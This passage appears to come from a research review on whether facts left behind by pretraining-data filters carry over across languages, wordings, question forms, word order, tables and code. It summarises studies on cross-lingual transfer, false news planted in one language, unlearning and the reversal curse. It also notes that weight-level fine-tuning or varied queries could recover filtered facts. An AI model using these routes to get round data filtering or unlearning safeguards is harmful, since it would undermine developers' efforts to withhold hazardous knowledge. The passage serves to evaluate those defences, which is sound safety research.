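Deleting only the sentences that state a fact was not enough to remove it. Of the facts the model got wrong in English, it still answered 30.1 percent correctly in Persian, and it can't have carried those over from English. After the strict removal this fell to 24.4 percent, about the same as for the model that had seen no Persian. The team suspects that the model picked up the facts from neighbouring sentences, since an article can name Einstein in one sentence and mention physics in the next. A filter that deletes offending sentences but keeps the rest of the page could leave similar evidence behind.

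The strict removal condition gives the best estimate of transfer. Its rate of 39.9 percent is 12 points above the 27.5 percent of the model trained without Persian. If both models guess equally well, about 17 percent of the facts that the model answered correctly in English carried over to Persian. This is probably an underestimate, because some of the correct English answers were also guesses, and in those cases the model had no fact to transfer. A model trained only on Persian got 32.8 percent of the English questions right, compared with 51.6 percent for the model in the strict removal condition.

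The same model's transfer rate was 49.9 percent instead of 39.9 when the questions were made easier by drawing the wrong answers at random from the same relation.

The neutral sentences appeared to lower the transfer rate by about 4 points. But when the team tested the models with ordinary questions instead of fill-in-the-blank statements, the model trained on neutral sentences did about 3 points better in Persian than the one trained with strict removal. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether seeing a name in Persian helps a model use its English knowledge.

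### Facts that are common in English

Transfer in the Persian experiment depended heavily on how often the subject of a fact appeared in the English corpus. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, the transfer rate after strict removal was close to that of the model with no Persian. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, it was 46 to 51 percent. Even for subjects with 1 million to 10 million English mentions, the rate was higher with the full Persian corpus, at 82 percent.

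Facts about the Persian-speaking world transferred less often than the others (25.0 versus 41.5 percent). Their subjects had a median of 284 mentions in the English corpus, compared with 196,000 for the rest. But the model answered few of these questions correctly in English, so the 25 percent is about 6 facts out of 24, which is too few to conclude much from.

The dependence on frequency is good news for developers, because a filter is likely to miss only a few copies of a text, and this model carried over almost nothing about subjects that were rare in the source language. The comparison isn't exact, because the counts include every sentence that mentions a subject, and most of those don't state the fact in question. The model also learned English first and then Persian, whereas commercial developers usually mix languages throughout pretraining.

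The bigger doubt is whether the result holds for larger models. The model has 572 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the result fits the low cross-lingual equivalence scores of the small models in pretraining experiments with invented facts. The Linköping team points out that Goldman and colleagues found little improvement in transfer with size, but only observed released models and did not change any training data. The team writes that it is an open question whether larger models would also fail to transfer facts after a controlled removal.

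### Stray text in corpora filtered to English

Filters that remove a language from a corpus miss some text, as other data filters do. OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) on 40 gigabytes of web text from which it had removed non-English pages, but a language detector still found about 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000. Researchers who trained translation systems without translated examples typically used about 500 times as much French.

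GPT-2 could still translate a little. Given a few pairs of English and French sentences in the prompt, it scored 11.5 BLEU on a standard test of translation from French into English. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Several earlier systems that had learned without translated examples did worse, but the best of them scored 33.5. From English into French, GPT-2 scored only 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. It probably did better into English because that direction relies mostly on its knowledge of English.

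A filter that lets through one part in 4,000 may still be useful for withholding facts. Translating is a skill, and nearly every sentence in French helps a model learn French, so ten megabytes provide over a million useful words. If a filter for a hazardous subject missed the same amount of text, any particular fact might appear in that text only once or twice.

English corpora like GPT-2's often contain foreign text. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) used a language classifier to look for it in six popular English corpora. They estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million foreign tokens. The web corpora had the most, including C4, even though its creators had already used a classifier to exclude other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer think it is probably impossible to remove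 all foreign text from a web corpus of this size.

They also read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. In OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's corpus, 175 lines were entirely in another language and 12 were English that the classifier had mislabelled. Two contained a foreign phrase with its English translation, which is particularly useful for teaching a model to connect two languages. The totals are rough because the classifier did much worse on a corpus of stories, where more than a quarter of the flagged lines were ordinary English.

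Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested English models in about 50 languages, on predicting text and labelling parts of speech. RoBERTa, whose training data was 0.78 percent non-English, tended to do better in languages it had seen more of. Its performance correlated more strongly with the amount of training text in a language (0.51 to 0.69 in absolute value, depending on the task and model version) than with the language's similarity to English (0.26 to 0.35). The pattern was weaker for BERT and T5, probably in part because they have no tokens for many foreign characters.

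Earlier researchers had concluded that such models could transfer skills to languages they had never seen, but the models had seen some text in each of those languages. Researchers could make a similar mistake about facts. The English model in the Persian experiment did better than chance on Persian questions, and stray Persian in its English corpus could be part of the reason. But Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not test factual recall, so their work doesn't show how many facts a model picks up from stray text.

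### Teaching a model facts that are newer than it is

Another way to control what a model has seen is to use facts that did not exist when it was trained. *LiveCLKTBench* takes them from films, music videos and sports matches that came out or took place at least six months after the model's training cutoff. A program prompts the model to describe each one and discards any that the model's training data seem to have covered. It then trains the model further on documents about the rest, all in one language, and tests it with four-option questions in the other languages. One question is about the final score of a baseball game between Los Angeles and Toronto.

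The researchers tested six open models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in English, French, Spanish, Japanese and Mandarin Chinese. The items were 30 films, 30 music videos and 20 matches from January to August 2025. On average, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 answered 41.4 percent of the questions correctly in both languages, with a transfer rate of 73.5 percent. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 answered 22.1 percent correctly in both, with a transfer rate of 56.7 percent.

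The same two models had far lower transfer rates on ECLeKTic. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. ECLeKTic's are open-ended, while the new ones have four options, so a model that guesses at random will be right a quarter of the time. Some of the new questions are also easy to guess. One asks for the recurring theme in a love song's lyrics, and one option is "Love and longing". The program checks whether a model recognises the song, but a model that doesn't could still choose that answer in any language. A baseball score is harder to guess, but it is written in digits, so the model doesn't have to translate it. Sports had the lowest transfer rates for all six models, between 47 and 64 percent.

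The direction of transfer mattered as well. Models often carried facts from Japanese into English more successfully than from English into Japanese.

The researchers also compared models of different sizes within several families. Larger models did better throughout, but the gains shrank as the models grew. Size clearly helped with films and sports but made little difference with music, where small models already scored high. This is some of the better evidence that transfer grows with scale, because the researchers controlled the language in which each model learned the new facts. But it relies on the transfer rate, which Bajpai and colleagues pointed out also rises when a model simply answers more reliably. The shrinking gains are also ambiguous, because high scores have less room to improve.

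The experiment also bears on how few exposures a model needs to learn a fact. Each film or match had one document, and a model was trained on it at most five times. Dividing Gemma's overall score by its transfer rate suggests that it correctly answered about 56 percent of the questions asked in the language of the documents. That is well above guessing, but the training was short and concentrated on these documents, with a learning rate chosen for the purpose. A single document among trillions of tokens of pretraining data would have a much weaker effect, and later training would dilute it.

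### Does the gap close when the model learns more?

In *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) trained several open models further on English text about Harry Potter and about 200 invented authors, then questioned them in English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. After this training, the models answered more questions correctly in English but still did worse in the other four languages.

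The Harry Potter test is hard to interpret because the models had already been trained on text about him in many languages. Using invented authors avoids this problem, but the scoring introduces another. After training on English, the models tended to answer in English whatever the language of the question, so Chua and colleagues compared every answer with an English reference. A correct answer in French would therefore score worse than the same answer in English.

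They also looked for a barrier between languages in knowledge that models acquire during pretraining. A model may have learned the answers to a translated MMLU exam separately in each language, so they mixed five languages within each question. For example, the question might be in German, one answer in Spanish and another in English. The last column of the table shows the share of each model's above-chance score that remained after the mixing, where chance is 25 percent.

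| Model | English exam (percent) | Mixed exam (percent) | Share of score above guessing that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 41.5 | 32.2 | 43% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 52.1 | 42.0 | 63% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 60.2 | 47.9 | 65% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 60.5 | 48.6 | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 81.8 | 68.6 | 77% |

Every model lost between 9 and 13 points, and GPT-4 lost the most. By that measure, better models are no better at transferring knowledge across languages, though they are considerably better by the measure in the last column. Both descriptions are accurate. The five models also differ in much more than size.

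Much of the drop on this test seems to come from difficulty with the mixed-language layout rather than from missing knowledge. Accuracy fell the furthest when Chua and colleagues translated only the correct answer, and it rose above the level of the English exam when they translated only one of the wrong answers. The models apparently avoid an option in a different language from the rest, whether or not it is correct. GPT-4 also recovered to 77.7 percent after seeing five example questions that mixed languages in the same way.

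To reduce the gap, they took a small collection of Wikipedia articles in which a keyword search found nothing about Harry Potter, and translated each document, sentence or group of words into a randomly chosen language. Models trained further on this mixture did better on the Harry Potter quiz than models trained on the same articles in English. They improved even in languages that were not in the mixture, such as Chinese and Arabic. The articles can't have taught them about Harry Potter, so the training must have made knowledge they already had easier to use.

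This matters if a developer releases a model's parameters. A user might be able to make a fact that survived only in French more accessible by training the model on a few harmless articles in mixed languages, even if none of them cover the subject. However, the improvement on the mixed MMLU exam was small. Llama 3 went from 48.6 to 50.9 percent with word-level mixing.

### False news planted in one language

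Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, simulated a filter that catches harmful text in English but misses it in another language. They took 100 real news stories and added a false detail to each, such as a leaked report that artworks in a New York exhibition contained subliminal messages. They had GPT-4o write 100 articles about the true version of each story and 20 about the false one. They then trained nine copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the true articles in English and the false ones in a different language for each copy: English, German, French, Chinese, Russian, Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian.

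To see how far the false details had spread, the researchers asked each model 100 questions about them in each of the nine languages. Another model judged whether each answer contained the false detail. In the language of the false articles, at least 60 of the 100 answers did. When the articles and questions were both in widely used languages, such as German and Chinese, the count was often above 40. A model trained only on the true articles gave almost no false answers, so the wording of the questions alone did not produce them.

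False facts spread less from Hausa than from the other languages. The model with false articles in Hausa gave 82 false answers in Hausa and at most 11 in any other language. Lu and Koehn also write that English questions drew at least 20 false answers whatever the language of the articles, which contradicts the maximum of 11. The model was weaker in Hausa to begin with, which may explain why the false facts spread less.

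For the larger languages, though, this is far more transfer than in the Persian experiment, and it took only 20 articles per story. Llama 3 is about 14 times as large as the Persian model, but size is only one of several possible explanations. The false articles came near the end of training, so there was little later training to weaken their effect. The model had also been trained on 100 English articles about the same exhibition, so it only had to attach one new detail to a subject it had learned well in English. Because most of each false article repeated content from the English articles, the two sets in effect taught the model how to translate the story.

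A filter could easily create the same situation by removing English texts that give the dangerous details of a technique but keeping harmless introductions to it. The model would then know the subject well in English, and a handful of German or Chinese texts might be enough to supply the missing details. This result is less reassuring for developers than the Persian one, where the model never saw the subject's name in the target language.

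### Removing the planted facts again

Lu and Koehn next tried to make the models forget the false details through unlearning, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to make unwanted text less probable. At the same time, they kept training the models on true articles to preserve the models' other knowledge.

When the false articles had been in English, unlearning in English eliminated 94 percent of the false answers, whatever the language of the question. When the articles had been in another language, unlearning in English eliminated 90 percent of the false answers to English questions, but only 55 percent of those to questions in the articles' language, where the number then stopped falling. A developer who tested only in English would therefore have overestimated how well the unlearning had worked.

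Unlearning in the language of the false articles removed 97 percent of the false answers in that language and 84 percent in less widely used languages, but it made false answers to English questions 11 percent more common. Unlearning in 20 unrelated languages reduced false answers in the three of those languages that Lu and Koehn checked, but increased them by 30 percent in English and by 117 percent in the less widely used of the original languages. Only unlearning in a mixture of English and the language of the false articles removed nearly all the false answers in every language.

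Lu and Koehn suggest that unlearning finds a shortcut, blocking the fact in one language and pushing it into others. Even if "pushing" is the wrong word, the results are hard to explain if a model keeps one copy of each fact for all languages, because unlearning the fact in one language should then remove it in all of them. The results also limit how useful unlearning is for removing facts that a filter missed. The method that worked requires the developer to know which language the missed texts were in, and a developer who knew that could have removed the texts in the first place.

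### Editing a single answer

Model editing changes a model's response to one question without training it on a set of articles, and aims to leave everything else unchanged. *Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing* (2022) made such changes in English and tested whether the model also gave the new response to the same input in other languages. Simply training the model on the English example rarely changed its responses in other languages. Specialised editors, which are networks that learn how to adjust a model's parameters, did somewhat better even when trained only on English, and much better when trained on all the languages.

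One of the tests was XNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, so part of the result concerns these judgements rather than facts. Edits may also fail to carry over to other languages because of the method, since editing methods are designed to change as little as possible. But *MPN* (2024) found that some edits do carry over, and attributed this mainly to the multilingual model rather than the editing method.

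Editing experiments so far reveal little about the effect of scale. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) trained models to apply an edit made in one language to another, and reports better results than earlier methods, but its largest models had 7 billion parameters. Its results, like those from training on mixed-language articles, suggest that developers can add some of the sharing that pretraining fails to produce, so they should test a filter both before and after such training.

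## Transfer across wordings, question forms and word order

When a filter misses an English text, a fact in it may remain in the training data in only one wording, while people ask about it in many others. These wordings usually share the tokens for the names involved, which removes the main obstacle to transfer that Gaber and colleagues found between English and Arabic. Models still fail to transfer some facts from one English form to another, and their success depends heavily on what else they were trained on.

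### Repeating a sentence or rewording it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained a model of 124 million parameters only on these biographies, then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people to teach it the question format. They tested it on questions about the other half.

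They kept the model and the training settings the same and varied only the biographies.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly (percent) |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7 |
| Five, reworded, with the facts in the same order | 41 |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70 |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6 |

With one biography per person, the model could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered hardly any questions about them. Most of its few correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the text. Neither more repetition nor a larger model helped. A version with 682 million parameters failed in the same way after going through the biographies 1,350 times. Adding French translations, another form of rewording, raised accuracy to about 40 percent, though Allen-Zhu and Li mention this only in passing.

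To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier could not predict the employer until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had apparently learned that whoever was born on a certain day and went to a certain university works for Meta, and had not connected the job to the person. A question contains only the person's name, so the model could not use this knowledge to answer it. With five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could predict all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the model had read the name.

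A web corpus is different because it describes many people and things in varied ways, even if it describes others only once. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by adding another 100,000 people to the training data, each with five varied biographies. Accuracy on the people with a single biography rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although their biographies hadn't changed. General text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the varied text has to resemble the single biographies. This is a problem for filtering because a model trained on varied descriptions of thousands of harmless chemicals may be able to use what it learned about a dangerous one from a single wording. But the model in this experiment saw each biography many times, and a passage that the filter misses may appear only once.

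*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) reduced the problem to 100 pairs of tokens, placed in random filler text from ten templates. The experiments varied the number of templates used for each pair in training from one to nine, without changing how often the model saw the pair. Recall always became perfect in the templates used for that pair in training. With only one or two such templates, recall in new ones often failed badly, and longer training couldn't fix this if the templates placed the pair in different positions. If every template placed the pair in the same positions, low variety only slowed learning. After 3,000 training steps, intermediate variety gave the best recall in new templates, and high variety overtook low variety only with more training.

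Every fact in that experiment had the same amount of variety, so the model never had well-covered facts to learn from. Chang and colleagues came closer to real pretraining by resuming the training of the open OLMo models on ordinary text and inserting passages of invented facts, either ten times word for word, ten times in paraphrase, or once. With paraphrases, the model's gains on reworded sentences were almost as large as on the original ones. Verbatim repetition made the reworded sentences even more probable at first, but the model then forgot faster, and by the end the two methods had produced about equal gains.

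So OLMo learned something from one repeated wording that it could use in another, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's model learned almost nothing usable. OLMo's earlier training on at least 170 billion tokens of varied text may explain the difference. The tests also differed. Chang and colleagues measured probabilities, and an answer can become more probable without becoming the one the model gives.

### Facts in reverse order

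Rewording a fact works less well when every version mentions the same thing first. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They gave the name first for 30 facts, the description first for another 30, and both orders for a third group, to show the model that facts can be stated either way. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order. They then tested the model on the first two groups, using prompts that were not in the training data.

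When the prompt followed the order used in training, the largest model gave the right name for 96.7 percent of the descriptions and the right description for 50.0 percent of the names. Part of that difference arises because descriptions are harder to match exactly. In the reverse order, the model scored 0.1 and 0.0 percent, and when given a description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. The probability result was the same at all four sizes tested, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

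Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, but have trouble when they must recall it from memory. This seems to affect real facts too. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 percent of the time. They call this evidence tentative because they don't know what was in GPT-4's training data. The comparison is also biased, because the reverse questions covered only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly.

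*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence isn't always a fair test. If a text says that Rex is a dog, "Rex" is not the right answer to "Which animal is a dog?" Berglund and colleagues' test avoids this problem because each description was meant to fit only one person.

The likely cause is that training on a name followed by a description makes the description more probable after the name, but does not teach the model to predict the name from the description. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a model trained only on forward facts gives the right reverse answer no advantage over a wrong one.

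Changing what the model has to predict during training can improve its answers to reversed questions. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80 percent on a reversal test where Llama scored 0. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used every training text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but the names intact, and found much better performance on reversed questions. But even a model that answers in both directions may not have a single shared version of the fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that reversal worked only when training required the model to predict the first-named item. Evidence from inside the model suggested that it then stored the two directions as separate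 entries.

The word order in the copies of a fact that a filter misses could matter. An encyclopedia usually names a substance and then describes its effects, while someone with a purpose in mind knows the effect and wants the substance. Golovneva and colleagues say that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because so many facts are rare. Common facts tend to appear in both orders, which hides the problem, but filtering makes facts rarer. Still, the effect of word order is weak protection, because a single article often mentions a substance both before and after its effect, and a user can also go through a list of candidate substances and ask what each one does.

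### Learning how to answer before learning the fact

When a model answers one question about a fact and fails another, it may have learned the fact only weakly, or it may not have learned to answer that type of question. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. They call each way of asking for a fact a "request form".

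The researchers started with two copies of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, and trained both on 1,000 invented pairs of countries and capitals, using the same amount of text for each copy. One copy's text contained only statements ("The capital of A is B."). The other's gave the same capitals in five forms: the statement, a label with a colon ("Capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, a short dialogue, and an instruction to name the capital. In the second stage, they trained both copies on identical text that gave 1,000 new capitals, each about eleven times and always as a statement. They then asked for 300 of the new capitals in eight ways and averaged the results over eight runs.

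| Request | Correct after statements only (percent) | Correct after five forms (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |

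The last row shows results for the list form. Both copies had learned the new capitals equally well as statements and had identical second-stage training, so the gap between 0.0 and 97.7 percent must come from what they learned before they were trained on these facts. Training the statement-only copy for four times as long left it at 0.0 percent in every run.

The copy trained on five forms had learned something that didn't depend on particular capitals. It still answered 63.9 percent of the later list requests correctly when the first stage paired every country with the wrong capital, and 90.0 percent when the first stage was about currencies. Even limited training on the right forms helped. When Jang and colleagues wrote 5 percent of the new capitals in the five forms during the second stage, accuracy on the list form rose from 0.0 to 38.1 percent for capitals that still appeared only as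 statements. Writing 20 percent in the five forms raised it to 74.4 percent. Rewording 5 percent as other kinds of statement raised it only to 0.3 percent, so the model needed examples of the form and not just more variety.

However, the list form differs from one of the five training forms only by a dash, so the 97.7 percent is strong evidence that a model can apply a familiar form to new facts but weak evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar form. The two forms that stayed hard, "X's capital is" and "X capital:", share no pair of consecutive tokens with any of the training forms.

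### The context state

In the statement-only copy, success depended mostly on the last few words before the answer. Ending the list request with "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy from 0.0 to 94.8 percent. Jang and colleagues therefore examined what they call the context state, which is the model's internal activity at the last token before the answer. This activity is a long list of numbers that the model recomputes at each layer.

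Replacing the model's context state during the list request with the corresponding state from the statement request, "The capital of X is", raised accuracy from 0.0 to 96.3 percent. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on the statement request from 99.7 to 2.3 percent.

A state copied from a request about the same country might contain the answer, so the researchers also used states from requests about other countries. Accuracy was still 95.1 percent. States from requests for a currency gave 94.6 percent, and random states of the same size gave 0. The context state therefore seems to control whether the model retrieves the fact, and the rest of the prompt determines which fact it retrieves.

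The context state also matters while the model is learning. In another experiment, during the second stage, the researchers shifted this state towards those produced by other request forms, without changing the text. They then tested the model without the shift. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4 to 94.3 percent, compared with 10.0 percent after random shifts.

Testing a filtered model with only one form of question can therefore mislead a developer, just as testing in only one language can. Here, changing the end of the question recovered nearly all the facts.

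### Facts that survive in one form

A model trained on web text has seen lists, labels, questions and dialogues about many subjects. If request forms learned with some facts carry over to others, the model may be able to retrieve a fact in many of these forms after seeing it only as a statement. Filtering out the forget domain wouldn't prevent this, because the model can learn the forms from harmless subjects, as it did from currencies. Allen-Zhu and Li's work on biographies provides some support for this transfer. When they mixed questions about half of the people into the training data from the beginning, the model correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person.

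One objection is that Pythia had also trained on a large and varied corpus before the experiment, yet it couldn't complete a simple list. Its pretraining may have taught it the form too weakly, or the experiment may have undone some of what it knew, through two rounds of training in which every capital followed the word "is". The second problem would be smaller in ordinary pretraining, where a statement that the filter missed appears among texts in every form. The runs in which some of the new capitals appeared in other forms are closer to ordinary pretraining, and the model did much better in those runs.

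Transfer seems limited when a request names the country before the word "capital". Jang and colleagues tested four such requests, including "For X, the capital is", and the statement-only copy scored below 4 percent on all of them. Training on five forms helped only a little with the two they retested. But phrases like "France's capital is" are common on the web, so a model with enough pretraining should have learned this word order from other facts. If a fact survives filtering in one form, requests in unusual layouts are probably the least likely to retrieve it, but users have little reason to choose those layouts.

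### What changes in larger models

Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other models, none larger than 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last column again shows the effect of training on five forms first.

| Model | List form, after statements only | "The capital of X:", after statements only | List form, after five forms |
|---|---|---|---|
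| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 0.0 | 2.4 | 97.7 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 4.0 | 26.6 | 99.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 4.8 | 12.5 | 99.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 60.3 | 48.2 | 99.7 |

Without any special training, the larger Pythia model did better than the smaller one. It was also better in a second experiment with five kinds of fact, where accuracy on the list form rose from 0.2 to 11.9 percent for capitals and from 0.4 to 25.6 percent for currencies. But Qwen is about the same size as the larger Pythia model and far more accurate, so pretraining seems to matter more than size. Qwen's result is the best evidence here that a model can learn the necessary forms during pretraining. Jang and colleagues warn that their training may affect larger models, or ones with different pretraining, differently.

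In experiments by Behnia and colleagues, increasing model size did not make up for a lack of variety in the training templates. Ten-layer models learned faster than those with one or four layers, but none could recall facts in new templates when each fact had appeared in very few templates. However, these models were tiny, and they had no other text to learn the missing variety from.

*Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models* (Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues, 2023) tested a wider range of model sizes, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers collected the facts it could complete correctly, such as where Barack Obama studied. They then used some of those facts to train the model to pick the sentence that answers a question from a set of similar but mostly false ones, and tested it on the rest. A model that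 could use everything it knew should have scored close to 100 percent. Larger models knew more facts, but models of every size failed to use a substantial share of the facts they knew. As with the transfer rate between languages, this result may hide some improvement with size, because the researchers tested each model on a different set of facts.

A model can also gain more from each exposure without using a larger share of what it has learned. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, one exposure to an invented passage raised the probability of the right answer more in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one, including for reworded sentences. The first exposure had the largest effect. Both findings make a single missed copy more worrying, though the gain faded as training continued. A model already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens did not clearly gain more from each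 exposure than one trained on 170 billion. If varied text does teach a model to use new facts in other wordings, most of the benefit may therefore come early.

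## Transfer from tables, code and descriptions

A fact can also remain in filtered data as a table row, a line of code, or a description of something that no other text demonstrates. The evidence on these cases is much weaker than for languages. Nobody seems to have repeated Gaber and colleagues' pretraining experiments with tables or code in place of Arabic, so there is no estimate of how many table rows have the same effect as one sentence. Most studies of these cases instead fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a small set of examples made for the purpose.

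Many tests of how models handle tables put the table in the prompt, so high scores show that a model can read a table but are no evidence that it can recall one from training. In *TableSeek* (2026), a study of systems that search collections of tables, Qwen3-30B answered the questions from one such test without seeing the tables and got almost none of them right.

### Facts learned from triples

Databases often store a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Pulp Fiction, award received, Palme d'Or". In *SKILL*, Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could learn facts from triples and then answer ordinary questions about them. They used three sizes of T5, a Google model that learns by filling gaps in text. The training data included 35.7 million triples from Wikidata, a public database. For comparison, they also used 15.6 million sentences that software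 had generated from the same data. In both cases they hid the subject or the object and trained the model to supply it. Half of the training text came from ordinary web pages, to preserve the model's command of language.

They then trained each model on questions and answers, and tested it on further questions without giving it any documents. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly. The models in the fourth column received only more web text.

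| Questions | Parameters | Original model | More web text | Triples | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 250 million | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.4 | 28.2 |
| FreebaseQA | 800 million | 32.9 | 34.0 | 35.3 | 34.2 |
| FreebaseQA | 11 billion | 45.0 | 44.1 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| WikiHop | 250 million | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 19.8 |
| WikiHop | 800 million | 21.1 | 21.5 | 23.4 | 22.9 |
| WikiHop | 11 billion | 24.8 | 22.2 | 27.7 | 26.3 |

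The models learned at least as much from triples as from sentences. One reason may be that hiding either end of a triple teaches the fact in both directions, which ordinary left-to-right training doesn't do. But the gains are small, and T5 had probably already been trained on web pages containing many of these facts, so the triples may have reinforced known facts more than they added new ones.

Moiseev and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more from triples, but their experiment leaves the effect of size open. Compared with the models that received more web text, the gain on WikiHop rises from 0.9 points in the smallest model to 5.4 in the largest, but the extra web text made the largest model worse, which inflates the difference. Compared with the original models, the gain on WikiHop rises only from 1.8 to 2.9 points, and the gain on FreebaseQA rises from 0.8 to 2.4 and then falls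 to 2.2. It isn't clear which comparison is right, because the web text mixed in with the triples may also have harmed the largest model. That model also trained for only a fifth as many steps as the others.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence that triples alone can teach facts. Moiseev and colleagues trained the 800-million-parameter model on a database of 134,741 triples about films. On questions that need one triple, such as which films an actor appears in, the model's accuracy rose from 24.5 to 71.5 percent, while training on more web text didn't improve it. On questions that combine two or three triples, accuracy rose by only about one point. A model that has memorised a table can apparently use one row to answer a question in prose, but can't easily combine rows. However, the model went through the database about 380 times, so it saw these facts far more often than it would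 see those in a stray table that a filter had missed.

### Which training formats teach facts

In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of teaching models 126 facts about events in 2024, such as the Olympic Games and the Nobel Prizes. They fine-tuned separate copies of each model to answer questions about the facts, fill in blanks, translate the facts from French, or convert them to JSON, a format programs use to store labelled data. They then tested all the copies with reworded questions.

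Averaged over five models, accuracy was 53 percent after training on questions, 34 percent after blanks, 20 percent after JSON and 16 percent after translation. (The paper's text gives 48 percent for questions, but the figures in its table average 53.) Most models had scored 5 to 10 percent before training, so the JSON examples helped little. This is surprising because each JSON example also contained the fact as a plain sentence.

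Jan and colleagues suggest that answering a question requires more comprehension than converting a text. A simpler explanation is that a model can copy a fact that is already in its prompt, so it doesn't need to remember it. The copies of the model trained on questions had also practised for the kind of test they later took. When the test questions required applying the fact more broadly, these copies' average fell to 24 percent, compared with 16 percent for the copies trained on JSON.

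Larger versions of Qwen 2.5 learned more from every format. After training on questions, accuracy rose from 38 percent at 1.5 billion parameters to 72 percent at 72 billion. Accuracy after training on the other formats also rose but stayed lower. These absolute scores don't show that format matters less to larger models.

*From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) is the broadest comparison of formats. The researchers fine-tuned nearly 700 copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on facts about real and invented people, animals and companies. The formats were questions with answers, longer conversations, role-play, encyclopedia-style articles and worked reasoning problems. All are prose, so the study doesn't cover tables or code. Each fact received about 10,000 characters of training text, regardless of format.

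Models usually did best when the test resembled the training text, but training on articles taught them facts poorly whatever the test. Even when the task was to fill a gap in an article, training on questions worked better. In a separate trial, Zhao and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, and it then answered only 11 percent of questions about them correctly. The same patterns appeared in Pro and Flash.

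Numbers were harder to learn than other facts, especially from articles. The models usually gave a number of the right size but the wrong value, such as 912 donors instead of 578. If that also happens in pretraining, a model trained on an article that the filter missed might learn which substances a procedure uses but still get the quantities wrong.

These results are mildly reassuring, because a text that a filter misses is more likely to be an article than a list of questions and answers. But Zhao and colleagues warn that the results don't carry over directly to pretraining. In pretraining, text about other subjects may make up for the format, as it did in the experiments on request forms.

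### Facts that appear only in code

No published experiment seems to test whether a model can learn an ordinary fact, such as the year a company was founded, only from code, comments or a data file and then state it in prose. The closest studies are about what a program does.

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, trained models on the source code of Python functions, then gave them word problems that named a function without showing its code and required them to work out its result. In one set of experiments, half of 200 arithmetic functions came with worked examples and the other half only as code. The models were tested on the second half, so they had to apply functions without having been trained on examples of their use.

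To learn a function from its code, the models also needed worked examples of the other functions, from which they could learn how code relates to results. Those examples could come before or after the code of the tested functions. With their help, Qwen3-14B learned an algorithm about as well from one piece of code as from 100 worked examples. The models learned better from code than from the same instructions in English, though they were still less reliable than when the code was in the prompt. Cook and colleagues also report that results improved with model size.

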